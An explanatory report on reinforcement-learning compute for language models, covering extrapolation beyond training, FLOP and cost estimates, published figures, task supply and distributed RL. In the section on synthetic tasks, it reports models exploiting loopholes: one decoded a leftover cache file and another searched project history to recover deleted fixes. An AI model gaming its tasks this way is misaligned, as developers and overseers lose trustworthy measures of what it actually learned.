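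### Gains beyond the range of training

All of these estimates treat a model's ability as measurable when training ends. James Tillman questioned this in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (November 2026), which distinguishes models that stop improving once they use as much inference compute on a task as they did in training from models that keep improving beyond that point. He calls the continued improvement compute extrapolation.

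Suppose a developer trains a model to reason for up to 100,000 tokens. If the model can't extrapolate beyond that length, a user who allows it a million tokens gains nothing from the extra ones. Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 had this limitation, and that laboratories have begun to overcome it only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects extrapolation to be easiest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can detect its own progress.

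To make this measurable, Tillman defines N as the compute per task that covers 99% of the compute used in training. In other words, no more than 1% of training compute goes to tasks that use more than N each. This prevents a single enormous task from changing the answer. He then describes how well a model extrapolates with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. The slope is the value of p that makes this equation true:

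score at C = f(N) + p·(f(C) − f(N))

C is an amount of inference compute above N, and f is the trend fitted to the model's scores below N. Suppose a model scores 50% at N and the trend adds 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The trend then predicts 70% at 100 times N. If the model scores 60% there, it has gained half of the predicted 20 points, so the slope is 0.5 and compute beyond the training range is half as useful as the trend predicts. A slope of 0 means that compute beyond that range doesn't raise the score.

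If many models now extrapolate well, an RL run adds more capability than Ord's charts could show. He compared RL and inference over a roughly hundredfold range of compute, using models that, if Tillman is right, could not go much beyond their training. A newer model might use what it learned on short tasks to make progress on tasks that would have been far too expensive to include in the run. The developer would still pay for the extra inference, but only on tasks that are worth it, and would not have to pay for such long rollouts during training.

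Tillman points out that this also makes it harder to test for dangerous abilities. An evaluator with a limited budget may see a model fail at a task that it would complete with 1,000 times more compute. He believes that in many cases the ceiling will be between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times N, or there will be no definite ceiling. Outsiders can't easily check this because, although they can plot a model's score against inference compute, only the developer knows where on that plot the training range ends.

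## How much compute reinforcement learning uses, and how fast that can grow

In early 2025, developers could increase RL compute tenfold within months because they were starting from very little. How long such jumps can continue depends on how much compute RL uses now, and few developers publish that figure. An outsider can estimate it from the model's size and the number and length of the attempts it makes during training. The length of the attempts is often the hardest of these to find out, and it can affect the estimate most.

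### Counting the FLOP

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6 more, as in pre-training. If the developer trains on every rollout, an RL run therefore takes about

C ≈ 8 · N · P · G · T

where N is the number of parameters, P the number of problems, G the number of attempts at each problem and T the number of tokens per attempt. For a mixture of experts, N includes only the active parameters, the ones that a given token passes through.

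Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters attempts each of one million problems 16 times. The table compares its RL compute with the 9 × 10^24 FLOP needed to pre-train it on 15 trillion tokens.

| Tokens per attempt | RL compute (FLOP) | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 142% |

The rows differ only in the length of the attempts, by a factor of 50. That is enough to turn RL from a small addition into the largest part of training. A model may well use 20,000 tokens on a hard mathematics problem, and agents use many more. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes rollouts that can span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

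The length of rollouts can also change during a run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes training a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters. The team first limited rollouts to 8,000 tokens, then doubled the limit four times, to 128,000. A rollout near the end of the run could use 16 times as much compute as one at the start, so an outsider could infer little about the total compute from the number of updates.

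The factor of 8 is partly a convention. Shen and colleagues used 10 for their chess models, and Epoch AI once used 6 for a quick estimate. All these factors leave out most of the compute used by attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text, so the last row of the table is probably too low. Microsoft AI limits this growth by restricting five out of six attention layers to the previous 512 tokens.

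Compute is harder to estimate for agents, because they read as well as write. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls and each one adds 1,000 tokens to its context. The rollout ends up with 100,000 tokens, but if the system processed the whole context again after every call, it would process about 5 million. Developers avoid most of this repeated processing by storing the intermediate results. Microsoft AI could reuse 97% to 98% of them in its large runs, and an outsider who didn't know that could overestimate the compute many times over.

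### What an estimate may leave out

The formula assumes that every rollout goes into training, but developers discard many of them. Microsoft AI's model first attempts each problem 16 times, and the system drops the problem if the pass rate is below 5% or above 80%. Otherwise the model makes 128 more attempts, and the system drops the problem if the pass rate is below 10% or above 80%. The system also discards rollouts generated with weights that are too far out of date.

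These discards add relatively little compute. If ten problems have attempts of equal length, and the system drops six problems after the first stage and one after the second, generating all the discarded attempts, including the first 16 for each of the three remaining problems, adds about 19% to the compute for the 384 rollouts used in training. The increase is small because a discarded attempt uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 8 for one used in training, and because the system drops most of the bad problems early.

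Graders can add a similar amount of compute. A program that compares two numbers uses almost none, but Microsoft AI also used language models to judge mathematical answers, factual accuracy and style. If a judge as large as the model reads each rollout once, it adds another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or a quarter of the original total.

Simulators mostly run on ordinary processors and don't appear in these totals. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes clusters that each manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. Each machine can run a complete software development environment, including a browser. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) expected spending on such environments to become an important form of scaling in itself, with tens or hundreds of processors supporting a single realistic environment.

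Preparing for an RL run also takes compute. To sort its problems by difficulty, Microsoft AI had four models of different strength attempt each one several times. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* mentions guesses that companies use around 20% of their compute to generate data. If they are right, that is a larger share than many estimates give for the RL run itself.

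It isn't always obvious what "the RL run" includes. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with RL, one for science and mathematics, one for agent tasks, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then trained a single model on their outputs and finished with another short RL run. When a run collapsed, the team sometimes trained a fresh copy on about a million earlier rollouts and continued from there. Counting only the last run would leave out nearly all the RL that made the model good at reasoning.

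Failed runs and experiments often use more compute than the runs behind a team's published results. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), a small academic project, reports about 1,850 GPU-hours for its published experiments and about 4,500 for the whole project.

Companies show the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that less than half of research spending on compute went to the runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

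| Company | Research spending on compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies had disclosed their spending before going public, so the totals are reliable, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run costs. Without it, final runs would make up about 12% of the company's spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

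Epoch AI pointed out in May 2025 that RL could increase research overhead if laboratories had to run many experiments to find out which problems and rewards work. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one experiment on how RL scales can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. The upper figure is close to the compute used for the entire RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think, a well-documented open model with 32 billion parameters.

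### Why RL's share of the bill exceeds its share of the FLOP

Chips never reach their theoretical peak speed, and utilisation is the percentage of it that they achieve. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pre-training and less for RL. The main text of their study gives 5% to 20% for RL and the appendix gives 1% to 10%, so the exact assumption is unclear. The cost of a run follows from

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

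with the peak speed in FLOP per second.

The 20,000-token example from the first table can be priced using chips that have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and cost $2 an hour. At 25% utilisation, the pre-training run takes about 10 million GPU-hours and costs $20 million. At 10% utilisation, the RL run takes about 720,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.4 million. At 3% utilisation, it takes 2.4 million GPU-hours and costs $4.8 million. A regulator counting FLOP would therefore put RL at 3% of pre-training, while a company counting dollars would put it at 7% or 24%, depending on utilisation.

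The low utilisation comes mostly from the generators. They produce each rollout one token at a time, and much of that time goes into moving data in and out of memory. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 4,096 chips generated rollouts and only 768 updated the weights, although training on a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the job had trained on every rollout, each training chip would have done 16 times as much arithmetic as each generating chip. Discarded rollouts and tool outputs reduce that ratio, but each training chip still does more arithmetic. This difference lends some support to the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges.

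A FLOP count also doesn't distinguish between number formats. Cursor does part of its RL calculations with 4-bit numbers, which chips can process much faster than 16-bit ones.

### The published figures

Few of the public figures measure the same thing. Some come from a developer's own records, some come from company announcements without supporting numbers, and others are what outsiders inferred from charts. The table lists them in order of model release.

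| Release | Model | RL compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours, 3.75% of pre-training | Measured |
| April 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 GPU-hours, under 1% of pre-training | Hours measured, share inferred |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | About 10 times o1's | Announced in a chart, meaning inferred |
| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 FLOP, under 0.01% of pre-training | Inferred |
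| July 2025 | Grok 4 | About 10 times Grok 3's | Announced in a chart |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3.1 Think | About 134,000 GPU-hours | Inferred from duration and chip count |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | 20 times Composer 1's; all post-training exceeds pre-training | Announced |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Up to 85% of all compute | Announced |
| October 2026 | Evon | 763 GPU-hours | Measured |

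DeepSeek's run is the best documented of the early ones. The 3.75% Khatri and colleagues give is a share of chip time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pre-training at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million for all 14.8 trillion. Lambert's textbook gives 147,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1, the model DeepSeek offered to the public, which is about 5% of pre-training. Lambert's larger figure apparently includes the R1-Zero run.

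RL's share of compute was probably smaller in FLOP than in chip time. DeepSeek's pre-training figures imply that its chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak speed. If they ran at 10% during RL, R1-Zero's RL took about 1% as many FLOP as pre-training.

Before DeepSeek's GPU-hours were available, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1, about 20% of pre-training, assuming the model generated around 2 trillion tokens. That now looks much too high. Every chip would have had to sustain 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP per second, more than its 16-bit peak, to reach that total in the 147,000 GPU-hours used. At a generous 20% utilisation, those hours amount to about 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the estimate. Epoch AI had warned that the figure was very uncertain, but it was a careful estimate for an unusually open company, and estimates for closed companies rest on less information.

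When OpenAI presented o3, it showed a chart of AIME scores against compute but didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI argued that it must be RL compute rather than total training compute, because the first point for o1 has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but already scores around 25%, which a model with so little total training could hardly do. The argument is convincing, but the chart gives only a ratio, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL compute o1 started from.

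A model's good score reveals little about how much RL compute its developer used, because the developer may have first trained it on reasoning written by a stronger model. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron performed about as well as o1 and R1 after an RL stage of roughly 10^23 FLOP, but Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning written by R1. Microsoft likewise trained Phi-4-reasoning on reasoning written by o3-mini before its RL stage. Epoch AI estimated the compute for that stage from 90 updates with 512 rollouts each, using a rollout length of 10,000 tokens that it read off a graph. Much of the RL behind these two models had therefore taken place at DeepSeek and OpenAI.

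According to Khatri and colleagues, the leap in RL compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 was similar to the one from o1 to o3. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed RL using about as much compute as pre-training. Grok 4 was the first prominent model for which a developer claimed such parity, but the chart had no FLOP scale, so readers can't check the claim.

The next such claim came from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), which reported 20 times as much RL as for Composer 1, on the same base model, and more compute for post-training than for pre-training. If nearly all the post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL must have used at least 5% as much compute as pre-training, not far from DeepSeek's share a year earlier. Within a few months, Cursor went from that share to using about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. The score on Cursor's own benchmark rose from 38.0 for Composer 1 to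 44.2 for Composer 1.5.

Cursor's 85% figure for Composer 2.5 counts "additional training and RL" together. The additional training includes continued pre-training, in which Cursor trained an existing base model on more text, mostly code. The base model was Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot built with 32 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, pre-training took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 85% of the total would be about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. RL could account for most of that or for much less.

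Reports from 2026 often describe RL training systems in detail but omit the total compute. Cursor's researchers explain how they trained Composer 2 but not how much RL compute they used. Microsoft AI gives the number of chips in its largest RL job but not how long the job ran. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) does list the GPU-hours for every stage of the Evon model. RL took 763, compared with about 25,000 for the main phase of continued pre-training. These figures cover only the released model, not discarded runs, retries or experiments. The RL run had only 40 updates, so it shows that small RL stages still exist in late 2026, but not how much RL compute frontier models use.

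Two indirect signs suggest that the largest companies have moved the other way. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* infers that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, which fits Mowshowitz's view that the company's progress came mainly from reasoning and post-training. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that RL makes up more than half of the training work at Scale AI, which supplies data to several large developers, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. But this is a share of one supplier's work, and a company can buy many environments without spending half of its compute on them.

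Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which sets an upper limit on the compute used for RL in those models. There is still no public figure for RL's share of compute at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Why tenfold jumps have to slow down

In May 2025, Epoch AI considered what would happen if RL compute kept growing as fast as it had between OpenAI's o1 and o3, when it rose tenfold in the four months between their releases. At that rate, RL compute would grow a thousandfold each year, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold. RL's share of the total would therefore grow about 250-fold each year.

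At that rate, if pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, RL compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute catches up in about 10 months. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 15 months. Even a large error in the starting point therefore changes the date by only a few months. Erdil's estimate for R1 was probably at least six times too high, but correcting it delays the crossover by only about four months.

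After that, RL compute can't keep growing much faster than total compute. Raising RL's share from 50% to 90% would increase RL compute by a factor of only 1.8, and a company can do that only once. If total compute grows fourfold a year, the next tenfold increase in RL compute takes about 20 months instead of four.

This arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the two growth rates are less certain. The RL rate came from a single pair of models, and the total may not grow exactly fourfold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and finds that the leading laboratories use less than half of it. Anthropic and OpenAI could increase their share rapidly for a few years, but according to Epoch AI, continuing beyond that would require an economic transformation.

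If final runs take only a tenth of a company's research compute, the company can also make one run several times larger by cutting back on experiments. Like shifting compute from pre-training to RL, this works only until there is no more compute to move, and the company would learn less about what to do next.

Smaller developers can make larger jumps in compute because they can use other companies' resources. Cursor started from Moonshot's finished base model, and it is now training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. The slowdown applies most strictly to companies that already have the largest training runs.

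Amodei wrote in January 2025 that companies were working to increase their spending on RL from around $1 million to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Epoch AI converted hundreds of millions of dollars into about 10^26 FLOP, using the price per FLOP of pre-training. If RL ran at a third of pre-training's utilisation, the same money would buy a third as many FLOP. Spending on RL can therefore match spending on pre-training while RL still uses fewer FLOP.

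The evidence since then fits Epoch AI's forecast that RL would catch up with total training compute by 2026, if xAI's and Cursor's announcements are accurate. We can't tell whether growth then slowed, because the companies that would know haven't published compute figures over time. Epoch AI also left open whether progress in capabilities would slow along with compute growth. Better data and algorithms may have produced much of the early progress, and both could keep improving.

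### The supply of good tasks

A developer with enough chips still needs tasks for the model to practise on. Microsoft AI's search for programming tasks shows how quickly filtering can shrink a large supply. The team started with 102 million code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and looked for changes that fixed a documented problem and came with tests.

| Stage | Tasks remaining |
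|---|---|
| Change linked to a documented problem | 4.87 million |
| Software runs in an isolated environment | 2.08 million |
| Tests fail before the fix and pass after it | 745,452 |
| Environment and scoring work reliably | 265,617 |

About 5% of the candidate tasks remained. If the model attempted each of these 128 times at 100,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the collection would take 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 15% of the compute for pre-training on 30 trillion tokens. Matching the pre-training compute with this collection alone would take almost seven passes.

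Repetition becomes less useful as the model improves, since it learns nothing from a problem it always solves. Cursor's researchers never trained Composer 2 on the same task twice. Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its problems during training, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run continued, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. One way to create a synthetic task is to have an agent delete a feature from working software. The model then has to rebuild the feature and is scored on the software's original tests.

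Synthetic tasks make the supply much easier to expand, at least in programming, but they also need more checking. Composer 2.5 once decoded a leftover cache file to find the name and inputs of a deleted function. Microsoft AI's model searched the project's history for the original fix, until the team removed everything dated after the problem. A company that produces tasks faster than it can find such loopholes risks using its extra compute to teach the model to exploit them.

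The number of tasks alone can be misleading. Patel and Kourabi note that one RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 problems. Each had to be new to the model and as hard as the model could handle, and finding them took a lot of filtering and many trial runs. The next stage covered more than 20 subjects, but Alibaba didn't disclose how many problems that stage used.

Outside programming and mathematics, a shortage of people with rare skills often limits how fast companies can build training environments. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies, including environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. Building those requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire," he told Transformer. He thought companies that tried to expand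 too quickly would produce poor environments.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects AI companies to solve the problem with money. They already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and models can do a growing part of the work. Microsoft AI and Cursor use AI agents to set up programming environments. Tom Reed, formerly of the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that this will work for skills that exist mainly in the heads of experienced workers. Even if every employee of a chip manufacturer recorded and explained their work, he thinks that collecting enough material would take months and that the first attempt to use it would fail.

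The evidence favours Davidson's view for tasks that a computer can both generate and check. For other tasks, McIntyre's account of hiring is more informative than general spending trends, though he speaks for only one company and sells the product in question.

### Tasks that cannot be replayed

For reinforcement learning to work on a task with a checkable result, the model must also be able to try the task thousands of times. Dwarkesh Patel calls this property "grindability" in his 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A domain is grindable if many copies of a model can work in parallel from exactly the same starting point.

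Programming meets this condition because a developer can copy a project a thousand times and use each copy for a separate attempt. Online shopping doesn't, because a store would soon block a thousand agents going through its checkout, even though it is easy to check whether the right item arrived. Patel thinks this is one reason models have been slower to learn to use ordinary websites and apps than to program.

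Developers can build replicas of the websites instead. That takes a lot of human work now, but Patel expects it to become much easier as models get better at programming. He is more doubtful about training models to start a business, win a court case or run an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same election with one decision changed to see whether it mattered.

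His argument limits how much RL compute a developer can use productively in these domains, however many chips it owns, but models could still become good at them. The laboratories are betting that skills from thousands of replayable environments will carry over, though Patel treats this as an open question. Chetan Rane, who leads Scale AI's work on RL environments, told Kantrowitz that some of this generalisation happens but has fundamental limits. The shortage of replayable tasks matters much less if skills carry over well, but if they carry over poorly, RL compute will go mainly into software, mathematics and whatever else developers can simulate.

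### Waiting for long tasks

Long tasks use more compute per attempt, which makes it easy to use a large compute budget. They also take longer to finish, and the model can't learn from an attempt until someone or something has scored it.

At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of a million tokens takes 5.6 hours. If the developer waited for each batch of rollouts before making the next update, 1,000 updates would take at least 231 days. In practice, some machines keep updating the weights while others generate rollouts. The finished rollouts then come from an older version of the model, and training becomes unstable if that version is too old. Microsoft AI accepts rollouts from weights up to 40 updates behind, which allows 40 updates in the time one rollout takes.

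| Duration of one attempt | 1,000 updates, waiting each time | 1,000 updates, at most 40 behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 4 hours |
| 5.6 hours | 231 days | 6 days |
| 1 week | 19 years | 25 weeks |
| 3 months | 250 years | 6 years |

More chips would not shorten these minimum times. The delay is an inconvenience when tasks take a few hours, but when they take weeks it determines how many updates a company can make before the next model is due.

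The limit applies to the number of updates, so a company can still use more compute by collecting more attempts per update. It can also make better use of each attempt. During a long rollout, Cursor's generators switch to newer weights without starting again, which keeps the later tokens closer to the current model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor also added feedback on individual mistakes, which a single score at the end of several hundred tool calls would hardly reflect. For example, if the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the training system inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model to act as it would have with the reminder.

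Another option is to train on short tasks and rely on the model to extrapolate to longer ones, as Tillman described. Dwarkesh Patel is sceptical. He cites a remark by Amodei that models may get worse on texts much longer than those in their training, but concedes that he may be reading too much into it.

Patel and Kourabi expect the delays to be worst in physical environments. An agent that controls a furnace's temperature gets its result fairly quickly, but experiments in biology or chip manufacturing can only run as fast as the underlying processes. A laboratory could run many experiments in parallel to collect enough attempts, but each would need its own equipment and materials, which add to the cost of the RL run without adding to its FLOP.

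## Where reinforcement-learning compute can be located

The chips in a pre-training run exchange results so often that companies prefer to put them all in one place. An RL run is easier to spread out because it combines two jobs with different needs. The trainers, which update the weights, need very fast links to one another. The generators, which produce the rollouts, can work for minutes or hours between deliveries of new weights, so they can be in another country, as they were in at least one large run in 2026.

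In distributed training, one organisation runs the training across several distant sites, while in decentralised training, many independent owners contribute machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) urged policymakers to distinguish between the two. A government can regulate a company that trains across five sites, but a fully decentralised run might have nobody who could stop it. Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised system, since even runs on volunteers' machines had some central coordination.

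### Why pre-training favours one site

In a large pre-training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes its own share of a batch of text and calculates a correction to the weights. The groups must then combine their corrections before starting the next batch. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which processing a batch takes 4 seconds and exchanging the corrections over the public internet takes 60 seconds, so the chips would be working only 6% of the time.

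Faster cables can solve this, but they cost more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP for a model with 72 trillion parameters, spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each batch would take just under 5 seconds, so the sites would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5%.

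The distance is manageable, because a signal covers the whole cable in 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is harder to handle, because neighbouring sites would need a connection of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres. It concluded that such a run was feasible, but that companies would prefer a single campus as long as they could get enough power there, because a network adds permits, engineering work and points of failure.

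According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI has already used several data centres to train GPT-4.5, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5, though neither company has said how far apart the centres were. Sites can also exchange corrections less often. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 batches before the sites combine their results. In the example above, that would raise the share of time the chips spend working from 6% to 97%. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. The largest models that startups had pre-trained over the internet by mid-2025 also had only about 10 billion parameters.

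### What the two sides of an RL run exchange

A model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. The trainers can then process the finished rollout all at once. Kryś and colleagues estimate that an RL run can easily make 1,000 forward passes for every pass that calculates a correction. The generators don't need to communicate with one another between updates.

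Nan Jiang, an engineer at the cloud company Modal, described the resulting layout in *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (2026). The trainers stay together in one cluster, and the generators form "islands" elsewhere. The trainers send weights to the islands, which send back rollouts. The chips inside an island may still need fast links, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. The smallest unit that can move is therefore usually a server or a small cluster.

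Rollouts are small. If the generators store each token and its probability in 8 bytes, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes up less than a megabyte. Rollouts from mixture-of-experts models can be much larger. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that the generators also recorded which experts processed each token, so that the trainers could use the same ones. If a model has 60 mixture-of-experts layers and uses eight experts in each, these records add about a kilobyte per token, or roughly 100 megabytes for the same rollout. Still, generators can send each rollout as it finishes, whereas they can't use new weights until they have the full set. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also describes sending rollouts to the trainers as typically less demanding than sending weights to the generators.

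Generation takes up most of the running time of an RL run. Songlin Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo-DCR*, put its share at over 70%, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorHub*, wrote that it can exceed 90%. In Microsoft AI's largest RL job, 84% of the chips were generators. Generation's share of the FLOP is much smaller, because generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains on every rollout, only a quarter of the FLOP can be moved away from the main site while the trainers stay there.

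### How stale the rollouts can be

Long-distance links would slow an RL run badly if the generators and trainers had to wait for each other. In asynchronous RL, both work continuously, and the trainers use rollouts generated with slightly older weights. If the rollouts are too old, what they teach may no longer apply to the current model.

Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they allowed rollouts to be up to eight updates old. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of 3, 4, 6 and 11 updates on a model with 8 billion parameters. Results stayed within about 5% of a run without stale rollouts at limits up to 6, but training became unstable at 11. Microsoft AI's limit of 40 shows that some recipes work with much older rollouts. *ECHO-2* also cites an analysis in which the largest safe step size shrinks roughly in proportion to staleness. A team may therefore be able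 to use older rollouts by making smaller updates, but the model would then learn more slowly.

How much time this allows depends on how often the trainers update the weights. At ten minutes per update, a limit of eight updates gives the system 80 minutes to deliver the weights, generate a rollout, return it and train on it. The network may take up little of that time. In a run on Apple computers that Erfan Miahi describes in *RL Post-Training on Macs*, a typical rollout was about eight updates old when the trainer used it. More than half of that delay occurred at the trainer, where rollouts waited in a queue and were often used more than once.

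Long tasks make distance matter even less. If the trainers update every ten minutes and the generator keeps the same weights throughout, a rollout that takes 5.6 hours is 34 updates old when it finishes. A developer training on such tasks has to cope with stale rollouts even if all the chips are in one building, and a few more minutes of network delay add little to the staleness.

### Sending the weights

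The larger obstacle is the size of the model. Nan Jiang puts a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi at about 500 gigabytes when stored with 4 bits per weight. Sending those 4,000 gigabits over a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes about 67 minutes. If the model is updated every ten minutes, the weights would be nearly seven updates old when they arrived. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 40 seconds.

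Measured times are similar. Songlin Jiang and colleagues found that sending a full trillion-parameter model between two Amazon data-centre regions takes 87.5 minutes. The file was larger, at about 2,200 gigabytes, because it used 16 bits per weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that sending 62 gigabytes took 14 minutes in an earlier run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

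Most of this data is redundant, because very few of the generators' weights change from one update to the next. Trainers keep a precise copy of the weights and change each one by roughly a millionth per update, while generators use a rounded copy. In the 16-bit format BF16, a weight near 1 has to move by about 0.004 before its rounded value changes, which would take thousands of updates in the same direction. Smaller weights change sooner because BF16 rounds them more finely. In an internal run at Modal, about 0.5% of the rounded weights changed per update. Songlin Jiang and colleagues measured between 0.6% and 1.2% in six open models, though the rate rose to about 2% later in training for two of them.

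The trainers can therefore send only the weights that changed. If 1% changed, 500 gigabytes shrink to 5, which takes 40 seconds on the slow link. The message also has to identify those weights. If the changes are scattered at random, this takes at least

N · H(p)

bits, where N is the number of weights, p is the share that changed, and H is the same function that gives the information in a verdict of right or wrong. At p = 0.01, H is 0.081 bits. A 500-gigabyte model has about 250 billion weights at 16 bits each, or a trillion at 4 bits each.

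| What the trainers send | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 500 GB | 4,000 seconds | 40 seconds |
| New values of the 1% that changed | 5 GB | 40 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| New values and locations, 16-bit weights | 7.5 GB | 60 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| New values and locations, 4-bit weights | 15 GB | 121 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

For the 4-bit model, identifying which weights changed takes twice as much data as giving their new values. Nan Jiang's estimate of about 500 megabytes per update therefore looks too low for a model of this size. If 0.5% of the weights change, as in Modal's own run, an update would need at least about 8 gigabytes, unless the changes cluster in a way that takes less data to describe.

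Compression can shrink the update further, because a changed weight usually differs from its old value only in the last few bits. Songlin Jiang and colleagues tested this on a 120-billion-parameter model in which 3% of the weights changed. The update, including the locations of the changed weights, was 5.9 gigabytes, or 2.4% of the full model. Getting the new weights running in the other region took about 25 seconds, compared with 750 seconds just to transfer the full model. For a trillion-parameter model with 3% to 5% of the weights changing, an update took between 150 and 300 seconds.

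The number of chips at the remote site makes little difference if the site receives the update once and copies it locally. Ye and colleagues tested this at ByteDance with a 9-billion-parameter model and eight generator chips in a second data centre. When every copy of the model fetched its weights over the long-distance link, each chip waited 7.8 seconds. When only one copy used the link and the others got the weights from it, that copy waited 2.5 seconds and the others less than half a second.

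The small number of weights that change may depend on the optimiser, the rule that turns corrections into changes to the weights. The measurements above come from runs with Adam, an optimiser that keeps each change small. Some developers, including Moonshot, have begun to use a different optimiser, Muon. Nan Jiang lists it as an open question whether so few weights would still change with Muon.

### Experiments with scattered machines

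Several teams have trained models with generators on consumer hardware: the startup Prime Intellect in *INTELLECT-2* (2025); Xiao, Fan and colleagues in *ECHO* (2025); and Song and colleagues in *ECHO-2*. The startup Pluralis followed with the Mac run in July 2026.

| Run | Largest model | Generators | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion parameters | Contributors' machines around the world | Completed, but the improvement is in doubt |
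| ECHO | 32 billion parameters | 3 gaming graphics cards and 3 Macs | Matched training at one site |
| ECHO-2 | 32 billion parameters | 76 gaming graphics cards | Similar rewards at 4.6% lower cost |
| Pluralis | 8.3 billion parameters | 14 Macs in four countries | 29% to 63% on held-out questions |

INTELLECT-2 came closest to fully decentralised training. Its report lists 18 contributors of computing power, most by an online handle. Kryś and colleagues cite a later evaluation in which the trained model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, though they add that the cause may be general problems with RL research rather than decentralisation.

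ECHO's results are cleaner but modest. The 32-billion-parameter model went through only about 40 updates on logic puzzles, and the team trained just a small set of added weights, which are much easier to send than a full model. The generators always had the latest weights, so the experiment did not test the effect of stale weights.

The economic case is weaker for larger models. ECHO-2 trained the 8-billion-parameter model to the same accuracy as a single-site run for 33% to 36% less money, mainly because a gaming card rented for $0.35 an hour, compared with $3.06 for the data-centre chip. With 32 billion parameters, the saving was only 4.6%. The two comparisons used different chips and software, so model size may not explain the whole drop. Song and colleagues left models with more than 70 billion parameters to future work.

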